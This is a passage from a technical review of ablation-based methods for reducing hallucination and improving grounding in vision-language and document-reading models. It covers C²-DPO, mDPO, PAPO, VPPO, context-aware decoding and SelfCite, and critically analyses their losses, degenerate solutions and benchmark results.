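Their method, context-calibrated DPO (C²-DPO), has three terms:

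$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(d(x)\big) - \lambda_c \log \sigma\big(d(x) - d(x')\big) - \lambda_u \log \sigma\big(d(x')\big).$$

The first is ordinary DPO with the caption, the second rewards a larger gain, and the third is ordinary DPO without the caption. Together they favor the order $d(x) > d(x') > 0$, in which the model prefers the accurate response with or without the caption, but more strongly with it.

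The table shows the share of responses with a hallucination. All the models trained on the same preference data, which comes from SENTINEL.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5, Object HalBench | Qwen2-VL, Object HalBench | Qwen2-VL, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no captions in the data | 27.4% | 6.0% | 39.9% |
| DPO with captions | 5.9% | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| With captions, plus the term for missing captions | 7.1% | 3.3% | 22.5% |
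| With captions, plus the gain term | 5.9% | 3.5% | 18.6% |
| C²-DPO (all three terms) | 4.8% | 1.6% | 16.1% |

Putting captions in the training data helped greatly and produced most of the improvement, even though the gain stayed near zero. The additional terms did less. The difference between 2.5 and 1.6 percent on Object HalBench is about three descriptions, since the benchmark normally uses 300. The paper also reports a 60 percent reduction in hallucinated mentions, but its table shows a fall from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, or about 38 percent. C²-DPO improved on DPO with captions for both models and on both benchmarks, so the effect is probably real, though small.

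The gain term also reduced hallucination when Ko and colleagues added it to SimPO and RDPO. Scores on science questions and on reading text in images barely changed. Their AMBER results leave out coverage, so it's unclear whether the models also mention fewer real objects.

### Widening the gap by getting worse

The gain term depends only on the difference between $d(x)$ and $d(x')$. A model can increase that difference by preferring the accurate response more strongly when the caption is present, which is the intended solution. It can also increase the difference by preferring the accurate response less when the caption is missing. This second solution is degenerate because it lowers the loss by making the model worse without the caption, and does not improve the model when the caption is present.

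Suppose $d(x) = 1$ and $d(x') = 0.5$. If $d(x')$ falls to −0.5, the gain rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and the gain term drops from 0.474 to 0.201 before weighting. But the model then leans toward the hallucinated response whenever the caption is missing. The third term of C²-DPO penalizes this change by rising from 0.474 to 0.974.

The weights determine whether the penalty is large enough. With LLaVA's weights, $\lambda_c = 0.3$ and $\lambda_u = 0.5$, the degenerate move raises the total loss in this example by 0.168. For Qwen, Ko and colleagues swapped the two weights, and the loss rises by only 0.014. At the start of training, when both scores are zero, lowering $d(x')$ even reduces the loss under Qwen's weights. If $d(x)$ stayed at zero, the gain term and the third term would balance at $d(x') = \log(0.3/0.5)$, or about −0.5. The third term therefore limits the degenerate solution but doesn't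 always prevent it. Ordinary DPO probably helps too, because the two inputs share a photo and both responses, so training that raises $d(x)$ will usually raise $d(x')$ as well.

The results for Qwen fit this account. Its hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 2.5 to 3.5 percent when Ko and colleagues added the gain term without the third term, but fell to 1.6 percent with all three terms. LLaVA's rate, however, stayed at 5.9 percent when they added the gain term alone.

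mDPO's image term allows a similar solution. The anchor protects the accurate response's probability under the intact photo, but no term protects the model's behavior under the damaged one. MMHalBench, Object HalBench and AMBER wouldn't normally reveal this damage because their photos are intact.

Copying the third term of C²-DPO is not an obvious fix for image pairs. When only the caption is missing, the photo still shows which response is right, so the model should still prefer that response. When the photo of the dinner table is missing, nothing shows whether there were forks. Training the model to prefer the description that leaves out forks anyway would teach it to judge from the text, which image pairs are supposed to prevent.

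Ko and colleagues tested versions of C²-DPO that kept the caption but removed the image or added noise to it. On Object HalBench, these versions did about as well as the one that removed the caption. On AMBER, 18.2 percent of responses had a hallucination for the version that removed the image and 18.1 percent for the version that added noise, slightly more than the 17.5 percent for DPO with captions. Ko and colleagues think damaging the image weakens the contrast because it removes the main evidence for the response. Another reason may be that the third term pushes the model to choose correctly without that evidence.

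### Learning to reject damaged photos

Wu and colleagues criticize image pairs for allowing the shortcut described in the first section, where the model learns to detect image damage. If the rejected photo is always cropped or noisy, the model can lower its loss by making every response less probable when a photo looks damaged.

Their remedy uses two natural-looking photos that differ in one detail, such as an object, a color, a count or a position. Each photo has its own accurate response. In one half of the loss, the first photo is the right match for its response and the second is the wrong one. The other half reverses these roles. A model that penalizes the second photo regardless of the response lowers one half of the loss but raises the other, so it gains nothing from detecting signs of editing.

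They tested this on a version of LLaVA that accepts several images, using about 11,000 photo pairs. The full method improved nine benchmark measures by an average of 8.6 percent, compared with 6.0 percent for a one-sided version. This supports the claim that symmetry helps, although it doesn't show directly that the one-sided model had learned to detect edited photos. On the same data, DPO and mDPO each gained 4.7 percent. On LLaVA-1.5, DPO gained 7.5 percent and mDPO only 1.4 percent.

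The remedy replaces content instead of ablating it, so it needs a second photo and an accurate response to it. It works poorly with blank images, which have no content to describe. Liu and colleagues found that their similar symmetric loss outperformed mDPO with every kind of rejected image except black ones. They suggest that black images lead to meaningless target responses. A statement that nothing is visible would be an accurate target, but the model could tell it from an ordinary description by its wording.

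The similarity of the two photos seems to matter less than the argument about shortcuts suggests. In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared photos generated from a text description with photos in which an image editor had changed one detail. The edited photos were closer to the originals, with an average CLIP similarity of 95, compared with 73 for the generated ones. The edited pairs were also harder for the model to learn. Yet across five existing methods and two models, using them raised average benchmark scores by only 0.1 to 1.2 points.

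### The term that does not cancel

Liu and colleagues also object to the mathematics of image pairs. DPO derives its loss from a reward of the form

$$r(x, y) = \beta\,h(y \mid x) + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$, the partition function, is a sum over all possible responses to $x$ and is too large to compute. Two responses to the same input share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels when DPO subtracts one reward from the other. In an image pair the inputs differ, which leaves a remainder:

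$$c = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log Z(x').$$

mDPO and similar methods leave out $c$. Liu and colleagues work out the consequence. Write $u$ for $\beta[h(y_w \mid x) - h(y_w \mid x')]$. Training on the full expression would adjust the model in the direction that increases $u$, with a strength of $\sigma(-(u+c))$. Without $c$, the direction is the same and the strength is $\sigma(-u)$. At the start of training, where $u = 0$, a pair with $c = 2$ should have a strength of 0.12 but gets 0.5. So the omission gives some pairs too much influence and others too little, but it never reverses what a pair teaches.

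One reply is that the image term doesn't need this derivation. Wu and colleagues treat their loss simply as a contrast between matching and mismatched photos, and a contrast can be useful even if it doesn't correspond exactly to a reward.

The experiments don't show how much the omission matters. Deng and colleagues found that models trained on image pairs scored lower than models trained on response pairs, by 1.97 points with generated photos and 0.56 points with edited ones. They attribute this to the partition functions, but the two kinds of training also differ in whether they compare images or responses.

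In their other, cleaner test, they show the model both photos at once and ask it to respond based on the first or the second, so two responses can share one input and $Z$ cancels. When they made the instruction differ within each pair, $Z$ no longer canceled, and performance fell by less than in the first test. In the same study, mDPO beat ordinary DPO in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.6 points, despite the omission. Removing the anchor from their own method lowered performance by 2.2 points, more than removing any other part.

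Liu and colleagues got a less favorable result for image pairs when they trained LLaVA-1.5 with DPO, mDPO and their own method on the same data. mDPO was more accurate than DPO on AMBER's yes-or-no questions (80.6 against 71.3 percent), but 19.9 percent of its descriptions on Object HalBench contained a hallucination, compared with 12.9 percent for DPO. The rate for their own method, in which the partition functions cancel, was 19.5 percent, so the omitted term can't be the main cause. Liu and colleagues attribute the hallucinations to errors about small details in the training responses. DPO learned from the same responses, so this explains the difference only if the errors do more harm through the terms that the other two methods add. That is possible, because both methods use anchors, which directly raise the probability of the chosen responses, including any errors in them.

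## Rewarding dependence on the image in reinforcement learning

Preference training needs a rejected example for every chosen one. Reinforcement learning can do without them if a program can check the answers, as with "How many knives are on the table?" In the most common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question, and the program gives each answer a reward $R_i$ of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The software then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

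$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If two of five answers are right, each right answer has an advantage $A_i$ of 1.22 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.82. Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in an answer with a negative advantage. Training also limits the size of each update and usually adds a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the model.

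A correct answer gets the same reward whether the model counted the knives in the image or guessed four because many tables seat four. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry questions with every diagram replaced by a gray canvas, then tested it with the real diagrams. Accuracy rose by 12.5 points from 17.5 percent, about half the 23.8-point gain from training with real diagrams. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training with gray canvases gave nearly four fifths of the gain from real diagrams. The 3B model trained with gray canvases still needed diagrams at test time, since its accuracy rose by only 1 to 3 points without them. So a model can use images when it answers even if much of its improvement came from training that taught it nothing about images.

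### How PAPO works

Perception-aware policy optimization (PAPO) adds a bonus for depending on the image. Its developers, Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind mDPO), start as GRPO does, by sampling answers from the intact image. They then black out a random 60 percent of the image's patches and run the model again to get the probability of the same answers under the masked image. Training maximizes

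$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x')\big],$$

where $x$ contains the intact image, $x'$ the masked one, and $\gamma$ is a small weight such as 0.01 or 0.02. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of the drop $s(y)$ from the first section over answers that the model samples from the intact image.

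Suppose the model is about to write the number of knives, and only "four" (correct) and "six" are possible. With the photo it gives "four" a probability of 0.8, and with the masked photo 0.5. The divergence is

$$0.8 \log\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \log\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19.$$

If the model learns to see the knives better and the probability of "four" rises to 0.95 with the photo, the divergence grows to 0.49. But if the probability stays at 0.8 with the photo and falls to 0.2 under the mask, the divergence grows to 0.83. The model therefore gets a larger bonus for only becoming worse at guessing than for seeing better. This is the same degenerate solution that the preference losses have. The bonus also applies to both right and wrong answers, so only the GRPO part of the objective favors correct ones.

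The software estimates the divergence from the sampled tokens by computing $r - \log r - 1$ for each one. Wang and colleagues define $r$ as the token's probability with the intact image divided by its probability with the masked one, while the standard estimator for this divergence uses the inverse ratio. The two versions give very different values when masking changes a token's probability a lot. For example, a token that is 40 times less probable with the masked image adds 35.3 by the printed formula and 2.7 by the standard one.

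### What PAPO gained

Wang and colleagues inspected 200 errors by a 3B model trained with GRPO and classed 67 percent as perception errors, such as assigning a length to the wrong side of a triangle. PAPO reduced the number of perception errors by 30.5 percent. Its average relative gain on their benchmarks ranged from 4.4 to 17.5 percent, depending on the model and the underlying algorithm.

The table gives average accuracy. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty for drifting from the frozen copy and skips questions where the sampled answers are all correct or all wrong.

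| Model and algorithm | Without the bonus | With PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 47.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO | 46.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DAPO | 52.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 55.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO with an entropy penalty | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO without the drift penalty | 50.2% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO without the drift penalty | 61.3% | 61.5% |

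The 17.5 percent gain is for the 7B model with DAPO, and that baseline collapsed late in training. PAPO had an entropy penalty (explained below) that the baseline lacked. When Wang and colleagues add a similar penalty to the baseline in an appendix, the gap shrinks to 0.9 points, or about 1.4 percent. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, also gave DAPO an entropy penalty, and it scored 55.0 percent on their eight benchmarks, compared with 55.3 for PAPO.

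In all five main comparisons, the gains were larger on tasks that depend more on vision. For the 7B model with GRPO, the relative gain was 8.0 percent on those tasks and 1.5 percent on the others, as one would expect if the bonus works as intended. However, about 60 percent of that model's total improvement came from a single benchmark, which involves counting objects in computer-generated scenes and on which accuracy rose from 73.9 to 89.8 percent. The average gain over the other eight sets of scores was 1.3 points.

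A model that learned to depend on images indiscriminately should do worse when the image is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues tested this by attaching images of pure noise to text-only questions. The 7B model scored 50.6 percent with PAPO and 50.8 percent with GRPO, so the bonus did no noticeable harm. The bonus slows each training step by about 19 percent for the 3B model and 42 percent for the 7B model.

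Training with damaged images can also raise accuracy without any bonus for dependence. *NoisyRollout* (2025) samples some of the answers from moderately distorted images so that GRPO compares a more varied group. It reduces the distortion during training. When Wang and colleagues tried it on the 3B model, average accuracy rose from 47.9 to 50.6 percent, slightly more than with PAPO, though accuracy fell on four of the nine sets of scores. Combining the two methods gave 51.9 percent. An improvement after training with damaged images is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to depend on the intact ones.

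### Which patches to mask

Wang and colleagues found that the bonus worked better when the mask covered random patches of the image than when it covered salient ones, which they located with the vision model DINOv2. They suggest that salient masks hide whole objects and teach the model to attend to every object instead of the relevant ones. This explanation is still a guess, because the attention patterns of the two trained models hardly differed.

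The amount masked also mattered. With the 3B model, the relative gain on vision-dependent tasks was largest, at 4.5 percent, when 60 percent of the patches were masked. It was 2.3 percent with 40 percent masked, 2.7 percent with 80 percent masked and 2.3 percent with a fully black image. The black image also made training collapse sooner. According to Wang and colleagues, using a black image encourages the model to attend to the image regardless of what it shows. The model can earn the bonus just by detecting the black image, whereas with 60 percent masked, the original and masked versions both show parts of the same scene.

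*Staying VIGILant* (2026) leaves the image unchanged and blocks the text's attention to it inside the model. On the adversarial POPE questions, this scored 86.9 percent, compared with 85.9 for shuffling the image, 85.6 for blurring it and 84.7 for blacking it out, which again did worst.

### How a model games the bonus

If the unbounded KL term has too much weight, the model gains more from increasing that term than from answering correctly. On the 3B model, average accuracy rose steadily with the weight, to 49.9 percent at $\gamma = 0.02$, but fell to 34.4 percent at 0.04, below the 47.9 percent for GRPO alone. Larger models collapse more easily, and without extra protection the 7B model did so at 0.02.

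The collapsed 7B model began with the problem and then drifted into unrelated words and numbers. GPT-4.1-mini rated its answers about 18 percent less relevant to the question than those of the GRPO model. The divergence also varied 8.4 times as much from token to token. A likely reason is that the bonus depends on ratios. A token whose probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001 percent under the mask has the same ratio as one that falls from 90 to 0.9 percent, and a model can easily produce improbable tokens by writing nonsense.

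Several signs appear during training:

- The perception loss falls sharply, presumably because the divergence it rewards is growing, while the reward for correct answers collapses.
- More and more tokens hit the limit on the size of an update.
- The entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, rises with both the intact and the masked image.

The rising entropy suggested the remedy. Wang and colleagues subtract a penalty for entropy in both runs:

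$$-\,\eta_1 H\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \eta_2 H\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x')\big].$$

On the 7B model, this prevented the collapse with a coefficient of 0.03 or 0.05, but not with 0.01. Penalizing entropy only in the masked run delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Penalizing entropy only in the intact run, or strengthening the penalty for drift, also prevented the collapse, with slightly lower accuracy. None of the tested settings prevented the 3B model from collapsing at $\gamma = 0.04$.

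The penalty may do harm that benchmarks with intact images can't detect. With most of the photo hidden, a well-calibrated model should be uncertain how many knives there are. Penalizing entropy in the masked run pushes the model to be confident anyway, and a confident wrong answer satisfies the KL term.

### Scoring single tokens

PAPO gives its bonus to every token, although most tokens in a solution depend little on the image. Huang and colleagues compared the model's predictions at each position when it was given the intact image and when it was given the masked one. The divergence between the two predictions was close to zero for most tokens and high for a small minority, mainly numbers, geometric terms and logical connectives.

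VPPO uses the divergence to decide where GRPO's or DAPO's ordinary signal goes, and doesn't reward the divergence itself. Only the 40 percent of tokens with the highest divergence contribute to the update, and answers with a higher average divergence count somewhat more. A wrong answer that depends on the image therefore gets a stronger penalty, whereas PAPO would give it a bonus. The model also has less incentive to increase the divergence, since the divergence only scales an advantage that correctness has already determined.

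On the 7B model, VPPO raised average accuracy from 55.0 to 57.5 percent over DAPO with an entropy penalty. Token selection alone reached 57.1 percent. When Huang and colleagues instead kept a random 40 percent of tokens, accuracy was 54.8 percent, and keeping the 40 percent with the highest entropy gave 55.7 percent. These controls are better evidence for the ablation signal than a comparison with plain DAPO, because they show that the gain depends on which tokens the method keeps.

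Later methods weight tokens differently. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces PGPO, which removes the image completely and gives each token a weight that rises with its divergence, instead of dropping tokens with low divergence. It then rescales the weights to keep their total the same, which stops the updates from growing. In captions, hallucinated words had a lower average divergence than truthful ones, as the language-prior explanation predicts.

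PRPO tries to remove tokens that react to the image for the wrong reason. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, found that many tokens with a high divergence under a black mask also changed when they added noise too faint to alter what the image shows. With $S$ for the divergence under the mask and $S'$ for the divergence under faint noise, they score a token as roughly

$$S \cdot \max\!\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{S'}{S}\Big).$$

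A token with $S = 2$ and $S' = 0.2$ keeps a score of 1.8, but if $S' = 2$, its score drops to zero. This filter catches general instability but not missingness bias. A token that changes because black patches look odd would be stable under faint noise and keep its full score. On the 3B model, PRPO averaged 54.0 percent, compared with 52.1 for VPPO and 51.7 for PAPO with DAPO.

*Thinking with Deltas* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two comparisons in the objective itself, adding a bonus for divergence when the image is masked and a penalty for divergence when it is lightly noised. On the 7B model, GRPO averaged 65.4 percent over ten benchmarks. The bonus alone raised the average to 68.1 percent, the penalty alone to 67.0, and both together to 69.7. Masking 60 percent of the image worked best for math questions, but medical images needed only 20 percent because heavier masking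 hid the fine details of disease.

Li and colleagues' scores for DAPO on the 7B model match those of the collapsed run in the PAPO paper on all eight benchmarks, and Gao and colleagues' scores match on five of six general benchmarks. Gains over DAPO at that size are therefore exaggerated in both papers.

A rerun by another group is less favorable. In *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, Cho, Park and Park (2026) trained all the methods on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, as baselines for their own method. On the 3B model, GRPO averaged 35.2 percent, VPPO 35.4 and PAPO 35.5. On the 7B model, GRPO and VPPO both averaged 42.0 percent and PAPO 41.1. They trained for one epoch and updated only small add-on weights, which may have limited what any method could learn. The choice of data may matter more. Wang and colleagues had classed Geometry3K as low to medium in its dependence on vision,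 because the question text often includes what the diagram shows. It is also the dataset on which gray canvases gave half or more of the gain.

### Choosing questions that need the image

If the text is enough to answer a question, a bonus for using the image discourages the easiest way to get it right. Another approach is to leave such questions out. *Truth in the Few* (2025) compares a model's output with and without the image for every training question and removes the questions where the output barely changes. For ordinary supervised training, *VisNec* (2026) scores each example by how much the image lowers the model's loss on the answer, and *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) uses a similar score to select both examples and tokens. The model can't game a score computed once before training. But a large drop in loss shows only that the image helped the model predict the answer, and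 some of that help may come from something as general as the type of diagram.

For video, the reward can require the answer itself to change. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) alters a clip in space or time so that the original answer should no longer hold. A correct answer to the original clip receives a higher reward when the answers to the altered clip change consistently. Unrelated tokens would add little reward here, because the reward depends on final answers and on answering the original clip correctly.

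Ye and colleagues, who ran the gray-canvas experiments, also built questions that a model can't answer from the text. In each, the model sees labeled points on a grid and must find, for example, the $x$-coordinate of the lowest point, which the question doesn't name. They trained with plain GRPO and no bonus. On scenes more crowded than any in training, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 42.5 to 87.5 percent. With these questions, training on gray canvases gave essentially no gain. When the researchers added a caption containing the answer to each training prompt, the model earned as much reward, but after 30 steps its accuracy without captions had risen by only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 points when it was trained without captions.

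Training only on these artificial scenes lowered accuracy on ordinary visual questions from 50.9 to 41.9 percent. When the scenes made up one third of the training mixture, accuracy was 51.9 percent, and the mixture still gave more than 80 percent of the improvement in finding points.

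## Removing documents and sentences from a text context

Language models often receive a document, such as a search result or a long report, along with a question. Deleting the document, or whole sentences from it, leaves ordinary text, so the model has no gray patch to react to as it might in a masked image. But the comparison is harder to interpret than with a photo of a dinner table, which shows whether there are forks on it, because a written description may be wrong or may only repeat what the model already knows.

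### Subtracting the scores without the document

Context-aware decoding (CAD) is the text counterpart of visual contrastive decoding (VCD). *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han et al., 2023) applies VCD's formula to the model's scores with and without the document, but omits the plausibility constraint, so any token in the vocabulary can be chosen.

In their example, the document lists Argentina's World Cup victories in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and the question is how many times Argentina has won. LLaMA, an early open language model, answered "Two", partly because its training data were out of date. "Two" also scores well without the document, so the subtraction lowers its score.

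Shi and colleagues tested CAD on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with supporting documents in which a random name replaces the original answer and counts as correct. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 9.6 percent with ordinary decoding and 37.7 percent with CAD. With the original documents, CAD raised its score from 23.8 to 34.0 percent. Two instruction-tuned models gained only 1.9 and 4.1 points on NQ-Swap and lost 1.5 and 3.0 points on the original documents, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the models' earlier training on those questions.

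Newer models follow documents more readily with ordinary decoding. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, tested two Llama 3.1 models and a Ministral 3 model on NQ-Swap. All three scored about 50 percent with ordinary decoding, and context-aware decoding lowered their scores by 0.6 to 5.4 points.

### When the document is wrong or adds nothing

NQ-Swap counts repeating a false name as correct, so it can't show when following the document is a mistake. The formula makes those cases easier to see. As with VCD, the true answer's lead over a false one after the subtraction is $L + \alpha(L - L')$, where $L$ is its lead with the document and $L'$ is its lead without it. The numbers below are invented, and $\alpha$ is 1.

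| | Lead without the document | Lead with the document | Lead after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory wrong, document right | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| Memory right, document wrong | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Both right | 5 | 2 | −1 |

The first row is like the World Cup example, where the document moved the model toward the correct answer, but not far enough to change its output. The second row has the same numbers with the signs reversed. The model favored the correct answer without the document and still did with a misleading document, but the subtraction changed its output to the wrong answer. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is true, so any value of $\alpha$ that corrects the first case also makes the second one wrong.

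In the third row, the document supports the right answer but also makes a wrong one more plausible. Tao and Agrawal give the example of a question about who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The passage names Michael Gambon, and the model answered correctly with or without the passage. With CAD, the model answered "Richard Harris", the first actor.

In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026; not the group behind RORA) measured the three cases separately. They asked each model factual questions without a document to find out which ones it could answer, then attached a correct or a false document. The table shows how often the output exactly matched the true answer. Each column covers 400 questions.

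| | Memory wrong, document right | Memory right, document wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary decoding | 89.5% | 1.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CAD | 25.8% | 0.3% | 36.3% |
| Llama2-13B, ordinary decoding | 86.5% | 1.8% | 93.8% |
| Llama2-13B, CAD | 66.0% | 0.5% | 72.5% |

When the document was false, the models almost always gave its false answer even without CAD. For example, all four models in the study named Lyon as the capital of France after reading a document that said so. CAD could therefore do little further damage in the middle column. It did most of its damage where the document was right, including in the first column, which covers the case CAD was designed for.

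Much of that damage was to the form of the answers. The subtraction also applies to the token that ends an answer, so if the document makes stopping slightly more or less likely, CAD makes it much more or less likely. Llama3-8B gave the right answer and then went on copying the document. Qwen stopped too early, shortening "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Mistral-7B produced rows of underscores and scraps of web pages, which a plausibility constraint would probably have prevented.

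Tao and Agrawal study passages that look relevant but don't contain the answer. Neutral regression is their term for a model giving up a correct answer after reading one. Asked when the United States normalized relations with China, a model correctly answered January 1, 1979, but it answered "1978" after reading a passage that mentioned a major announcement in 1978.

On questions with such distracting passages, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.4 percent without the passage, 36.2 percent with it, and 11.4 percent with CAD. These scores also require an exact match. When GPT-4o-mini graded the answers by meaning instead, including the passage raised accuracy for two of the three models and did not lower it much for the third. CAD still did clearly worse than ordinary decoding with the passage on all three, so the evidence that CAD lowers accuracy is stronger than the evidence that the passages do.

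### Deciding which run to trust

Both groups propose choosing between the two runs at each token. Tao and Agrawal's method, NWCAD, uses the scores from the run without the document if that run's confidence is high and the document barely changes the probabilities. Otherwise it uses the scores from the run with the document, or a subtraction method if that run's confidence is very low.

It is unclear how well this protects against distracting passages, because Llama-3.1-8B scores 66.0 percent with NWCAD in the paper's main results but 30.0 percent in another table, for what appear to be the same settings. Nearly all the benefit came from deciding which run to use. The method used the subtraction for only 1 to 2 percent of tokens, and removing it changed accuracy by at most one point on samples of 100 questions.

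Jiang and colleagues compare how confident the model is in its most likely token with and without the document. If it is more confident with the document, they subtract the scores without the document from the scores with it. Otherwise they mix the two sets of scores, which moves the answer back toward the model's memory. With false documents, this raised accuracy from 1–5 percent to 16–33 percent. But three of the four models got 72 to 92 percent of these questions right with no document, so they still missed most of the questions they could answer without one. The method also lowered Qwen's accuracy on Natural Questions, where the documents are correct, from 60.4 to 48.4 percent. A model can be confident in a false answer, so its confidence is a poor guide to whether the document or its memory is right.

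As with VCD, training on preference pairs that use CAD's answers as the chosen responses would pass these faults on to the model. It would learn to follow false documents, and perhaps also to stop too early or too late.

### Scoring a citation by deleting it

Deleting sentences can also help judge citations. In SelfCite, Chuang and colleagues number every sentence of the document, and after each statement in its answer the model writes the numbers of the sentences that support it. To score a citation, the software keeps the statement fixed and changes the document. Write $r$ for the statement, $C$ for the whole document, $E$ for the cited sentences and $C \setminus E$ for the document without them. Then

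$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E), \qquad \text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C).$$

The drop is the score $s$ from the first section, with the cited sentences as the missing part. A hold near zero or above suggests that those sentences are enough on their own. The reward is the sum of the two, in which the full-document term cancels:

$$R = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

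Suppose a caterer writes in a report that guests ate with only knives (sentence 4) and that the forks arrived late (sentence 9). The model writes, "The guests had no forks because the delivery was late." Given the whole report, the model assigns this statement a log probability of −8. This and the other figures are invented.

| Sentences cited | Log probability without them | Log probability with only them | Drop | Hold | Reward |
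|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −13 | −15 | 5 | −7 | −2 |
| 4 and 9 | −20 | −9 | 12 | −1 | 11 |
| 4 to 9 | −20.5 | −8.7 | 12.5 | −0.7 | 11.8 |

The reward correctly ranks the complete citation far above the partial one, but it ranks the third citation highest, even though four of its six sentences are irrelevant. Extra sentences usually don't lower the reward, because deleting more text rarely makes a statement more likely and keeping more text rarely makes it less likely. Chuang and colleagues therefore discard any citation longer than 384 tokens, unless it is a single sentence.

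SelfCite starts from LongCite-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained to write citations. For each statement, the model generates ten citations, of which about five are distinct, and the software keeps the one with the highest reward. In one case, a statement drew on sentences 302, 303 and 306 of a government report. The model's original citation omitted 302 and wrongly included 305, for a reward of 0.547. The best of the ten cited only the three correct sentences, for a reward of 0.578.

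In each preference pair, the rejected response is the model's original answer and the chosen response is the same answer with the selected citations. Both contain identical statements, so they don't differ in style or factual content. The researchers trained on pairs from 2,000 questions with SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need a frozen copy of the model.

GPT-4o judges how fully the cited text supports each statement (recall) and how much of the cited text is relevant (precision), and F1 combines the two. Average F1 over five datasets rose from 73.8 to 77.5 when the software selected the best of ten citations. Training alone raised it to 77.9, and selecting from the trained model's citations raised it to 79.1. The accuracy of the answers barely changed.

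Some of the gain came from citing more text. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several passages, selecting by reward raised F1 from 64.1 to 68.8. Always selecting the longest citation raised it to 65.1, with lower precision. When the researchers tightened the cap to 256 tokens, which kept citations about as long as the original ones, F1 was 66.4, so about half of the improvement remained. Rewarding only the drop gave 66.6 and rewarding only the hold gave 67.0, so both parts of the reward contributed.

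The idea of judging sources by ablation comes from ContextCite, a 2024 method. It deletes random sets of sentences, records the statement's probability after each deletion, and fits a linear model to weight each sentence. With 256 deletions, it reached an F1 of 68.9. SelfCite needs only two runs per candidate because the model has already proposed which sentences might matter.

ContextCite can also supply training data in place of LongCite's, which came from proprietary models. Chuang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on 11,000 answers with citations chosen by ContextCite. The model reached an F1 of 65.7, which SelfCite's preference training raised to 69.9. However, the initial training lowered the accuracy of the model's answers from 71.7 to 64.6 percent.

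### The length shortcut

If the rejected citation is shorter than the preferred one, Chuang and colleagues pad it so that the model can't satisfy the preference pairs just by citing more. If it is longer, they remove some of its sentences at random. The table shows results with and without this balancing, with precision and F1 for HotpotQA and lengths averaged over all five datasets.

| Training | Precision | F1 | Tokens per citation |
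|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| 2,000 examples, lengths not balanced | 62.9 | 60.5 | 152.9 |
| 2,000 examples, lengths balanced | 82.3 | 71.5 | 105.7 |
| 8,000 examples, lengths balanced | 75.3 | 64.4 | 195.2 |
| Randomly shifted citations as rejected | 50.5 | 41.6 | 88.8 |

Without balancing, the model learned the shortcut from a slight difference in length between the chosen and rejected citations, and it ended up worse than before training. This happened even though every chosen citation had a higher reward than the one it replaced.

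Balancing didn't fully remove the shortcut. The trained model still wrote longer citations than the original model. With 8,000 examples, the citations became more than twice as long and almost all of the gain in F1 disappeared. Chuang and colleagues think that longer training makes the model fit the biases in the preference data, and that SimPO does little to stop this because it has no frozen copy of the model. Another possible reason is that they balanced the number of sentences rather than tokens. If the chosen citations contain longer sentences, the model can still learn to prefer length.

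The last row shows a way to make rejected citations with less compute. The researchers moved the cited positions by 3 to 10 sentences at random and trained the model to prefer the original ones. F1 fell to 41.6, or to 42.3 when they applied the same method to the selected citations. Chuang and colleagues say that random shifts don't resemble the mistakes the model makes, so it learns little from rejecting them. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not a loss of more than 20 points. Perhaps the shifted citations were so easy to reject that training distorted the model's other preferences.

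### Repeated evidence and remembered answers

Deletion can miss good evidence when a document contains the same fact twice. Suppose sentences 9 and 12 of the caterer's report both mention the late delivery, and the model writes, "The forks were late." If the software deletes sentence 9, sentence 12 still supports the statement, so the log probability might fall only from −6 to −6.1. If the software keeps only sentence 9, the log probability might be −6.3. The reward is then −0.2, although sentence 9 is all a reader needs.

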